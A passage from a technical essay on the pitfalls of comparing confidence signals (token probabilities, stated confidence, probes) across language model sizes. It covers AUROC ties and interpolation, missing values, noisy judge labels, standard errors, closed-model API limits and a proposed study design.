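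Most of the inflation probably comes from the end of the curve. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the model rejects everything. If a model is right 70% of the time and has the same confidence in every answer, rejecting some answers at random wouldn't improve its accuracy, so the area under the curve should be 0.70. But a straight line from 70% to 100% gives 0.85. With 90% accuracy, the same useless signal would get 0.95. Linear interpolation therefore inflates the area for signals with many ties at the highest confidence, which four samples tend to produce when they usually agree.

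Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, which fixes this problem but assumes that a user must accept or reject a large group of tied answers together. In practice, a user could break the ties at random, which AUROC allows for. Stated confidence does better than token probability on AUROC here but worse on the other measure, even with correct interpolation.

They also removed most of the ties by averaging over the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630. To reach 98% accuracy, the model then had to reject 28.1% of its answers instead of 39.7%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so ties had little effect on ranking, even though they were a serious problem for choosing a threshold.

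A comparison across sizes should report how many distinct values each model uses. Rounding the token score to the same number of values would also show whether a different signal then performs better. If so, the difference may come from resolution rather than from what the signal detects.

### Missing confidence values

Ties at least leave every answer in the sample, whereas some replies contain no readable confidence at all. Parsing failures can be common in small models. Suppose a share $m$ of both right and wrong answers has no confidence value, and AUROC is $A$ among the rest. Depending on the values the missing answers would have had, the AUROC for all answers could be anywhere in the range

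$$(1-m)^2 A \;\le\; A_{\text{all}} \;\le\; (1-m)^2 A + 1-(1-m)^2$$

With an AUROC of 0.75 and 20% of values missing, the range is 0.48 to 0.84. With 2% missing, it is 0.72 to 0.76. These limits are deliberately pessimistic, but they show why a result for a small model that often fails to follow the format is much less certain than the same result for a large model. Treating missing values as ties at random positions gives 0.66 with 20% missing and 0.74 with 2% missing.

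For open models, researchers can avoid most of the problem by starting the model's next turn with "Confidence:" and reading the probabilities of the digits that follow. Otherwise, they should compare all the signals on the same answers and report the share of answers lost at each model size.

### Labels from another model

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether free-text answers are right. Even if its mistakes have nothing to do with confidence, they affect capable models more. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and $\beta$ the share labelled wrong that are really right. The measured AUROC is

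$$A' = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(A-0.5)$$

Suppose the judge mislabels 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.77. For a model that is right 95% of the time, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, because there are far more right answers to mislabel. The same true AUROC is then measured as 0.65.

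The measured gap between two signals also shrinks. If one signal has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the other 0.70 in both models, the measured gap would be 0.09 in the weaker model and 0.05 in the stronger one, so the signals would seem to converge as models become more capable. Wrong reference answers in the dataset have the same effect.

A judge's mistakes can also favour one signal over another. Braun and colleagues cite a finding by Santilli and colleagues that evaluations become distorted when a confidence score and a grading method share a length bias. For example, if a judge tends to mark long answers wrong, any score that treats length as a sign of doubt will look better than it is.

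Questions with exact answers reduce this risk. For free text, people should check a random sample of labels at every model size. For a strong model, they should also check most of the answers labelled wrong, since there won't be many.

### Few errors and many candidate locations

A strong model also gives less precise results because it makes fewer mistakes. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation for the standard error of AUROC in 1982. With $n_1$ examples in the positive class and $n_0$ in the other, it is

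$$\mathrm{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For an AUROC of 0.75 on 200 answers, the standard error is 0.034 if 100 of the answers are wrong. If only 10 are wrong, it is 0.065 with right answers as the positive class and 0.091 with wrong answers as the positive class. (These standard errors come from an approximation that assumes the two classes have differently shaped score distributions, so the choice of positive class matters when the classes are very unequal in size.) The 95% margin of error is therefore about 0.07 with 100 errors and 0.13 to 0.18 with 10. Readers can't see this difference if a paper reports only the number of questions, which is 200 in both cases.

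Choosing the best location on the test data inflates its measured AUROC, especially when precision is low. Suppose 32 layers are equally good and their measured AUROCs have independent random errors. The highest measured AUROC will exceed the true value by about two standard errors, or 0.07 with 100 wrong answers. In a larger model with 64 layers and only 10 wrong answers, the expected inflation is 0.15 to 0.21. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the real inflation is smaller. It still tends to grow with model size, because larger models have more layers to choose from and tend to give fewer wrong answers. It also favours probes over signals that can be measured in only one place.

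Braun and colleagues avoided this choice for U-Lens by fixing the layer in advance at two-thirds of the way through each network. For the probes they compared it with, they used 256 responses from each benchmark for training, another 256 to choose the layer and other settings, and the rest for testing. The procedure is sound, but it gave the probes little training data. Gemma's 256 training responses on MMLU-Pro would have included only about 28 wrong answers. A probe for a more accurate model can look worse just because its training data contains fewer errors, so the number of wrong answers in that data should be the same at every model size.

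### What providers of closed models expose

The strongest commercial models are also harder to compare because researchers can measure fewer signals in them. None of the three large American providers gives outside users access to a closed model's activations, and access to token probabilities has become patchy.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as its most intelligent model, or GPT-6.1 Sol, which it places close behind. Token probabilities are therefore available for some of OpenAI's cheaper models but not for its strongest.

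The documented rules may not match what developers get. A developer reported in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that a request for the 20 most likely tokens worked on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off but failed on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, also as of November 2026, describes a service that lets developers call Claude with code written for OpenAI's software. The service never returns token probabilities, even when asked for them. It also leaves out the model's reasoning, so researchers can't search it for hedges. The page does not cover Anthropic's own request format, but Merdjanovska and colleagues could not get token probabilities for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's service either, so they left that signal out of their Claude results.

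Google has apparently reduced access to token probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for them had stopped working for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and quoted an error message that the model did not support them. A developer posting as J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are individual reports, and Google could restore access at any time.

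Missing access to token scores can make the best signal falsely appear to change with model size. Suppose a small open model has an AUROC of 0.75 for its token score and 0.65 for its stated confidence, while a large closed model has 0.72 for stated confidence and no available token score. A chart of each model's best measured signal would show a shift from token scores to stated confidence, even if the large model's token score would have reached 0.80.

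Researchers can still include closed models when they study only stated confidence, hedging and agreement among samples, because measuring these signals requires only text. They can follow them from small open models to the strongest commercial ones. To compare these signals with token scores or probes, they need models in which every signal being compared is available.

The available settings can also limit text-based comparisons. Anthropic's page lists temperatures below 1 as errors for Claude 4.7 and later models, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on. Comparing agreement among samples would therefore require running the open models at a temperature of 1 too, and the services might still treat the samples differently.

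### A study that could detect a move

A suitable study would use at least four sizes from one model family, trained on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and numerical precision. The Pythia models nearly meet these conditions, but they are base models, whose outputs don't reliably include a confidence level. Researchers would therefore need to give every size the same instruction tuning, and the tuning data should not include examples of stated confidence.

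Saved training checkpoints would help separate the effects of size and capability. A large model partway through training may be as accurate as a small model at the end. Comparing these two shows the effect of size at roughly equal accuracy, and comparing the large model's early and final checkpoints shows the effect of further training at a fixed size. All the checkpoints would need the same instruction tuning. Matching accuracy also removes much of the distortion caused by different error rates, though the models may still get different questions wrong.

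Every model would answer the same questions with a short answer and a confidence in one reply. From that reply, the researchers would record:

- the entropy at the first token of the answer
- the mean and maximum entropy over the answer span, and the probability of the whole answer
- the stated confidence, both as written and averaged over the digit probabilities
- the activations at the end of the answer.

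A fair comparison would record token scores under the same prompt that produced the answer, and sample ten more answers to measure agreement. The number of tokens and an outside estimate of difficulty would serve as baselines. Carmichael's controls would show how much a probe adds to output confidence. A second round, in which the models reason before answering, would need a separate analysis because length matters much more there.

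Researchers would use one part of the questions to train probes, recalibrate scores, and choose layers, positions and aggregates. They would then fix these choices and use the remaining questions only for testing. To keep the number of layer choices equal across models, they could try the same relative depths in each one, such as every tenth of the network.

The main test is whether the gap between two signals depends on size. With $D(s)$ again for the difference between their AUROCs at size $s$, and $S$ and $L$ for the small and large models, the size-by-location interaction is

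$$I = D(L) - D(S)$$

With more than two sizes, one can fit a line to the gap, using the number of parameters $N_s$:

$$D(s) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \log_{10} N_s + \varepsilon_s$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is the change in the gap for each tenfold increase in size, and the hypothesis of no interaction is $\gamma_1 = 0$. To get a confidence interval, the researchers resample the test questions with replacement several thousand times, keeping all the models' answers and signals for each question together, and refit the line each time.

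Showing that the better signal changes with model size requires an interaction between signal and size, but an interaction isn't enough. The gap, measured as stated confidence minus token score, must also be clearly negative at one end of the size range and clearly positive at the other. Suppose stated confidence is 0.10 behind the token score at 1 billion parameters, 0.04 behind at 7 billion and 0.03 ahead at 70 billion. The slope is about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. If the interval for the slope runs from 0.02 to 0.12, the gap depends on size. But if the interval for the gap at 70 billion runs from −0.03 to 0.09, the data don't show that stated confidence has become the better signal.

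Detecting an interaction between signal and model size takes many test questions. The estimates here use the Hanley-McNeil approximation and assume that the small model is right half the time and the large one 90% of the time, that AUROCs are about 0.75, and that the random errors of the two signals have a correlation of 0.5. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.08 then requires roughly 900 to 1,300 questions, and an interaction of 0.03 requires about 6,000 to 9,400. Large benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions, are big enough, but most of the datasets behind the existing size comparisons are much smaller.

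Six signals form 15 pairs, and some could show an interaction by chance. Researchers should name the main pair before they see any results, and correct for the number of tests if they examine the others.

Resampling questions also does not capture differences between training runs. If the 7-billion-parameter model happened to develop an unusual signal, that signal would appear in every new sample of questions. Estimating this variation requires at least two independent training runs per size, which is affordable at 1 billion parameters but very expensive at 70 billion. A cheaper compromise is to repeat training only at the small and medium sizes and test the same prediction in a second model family.
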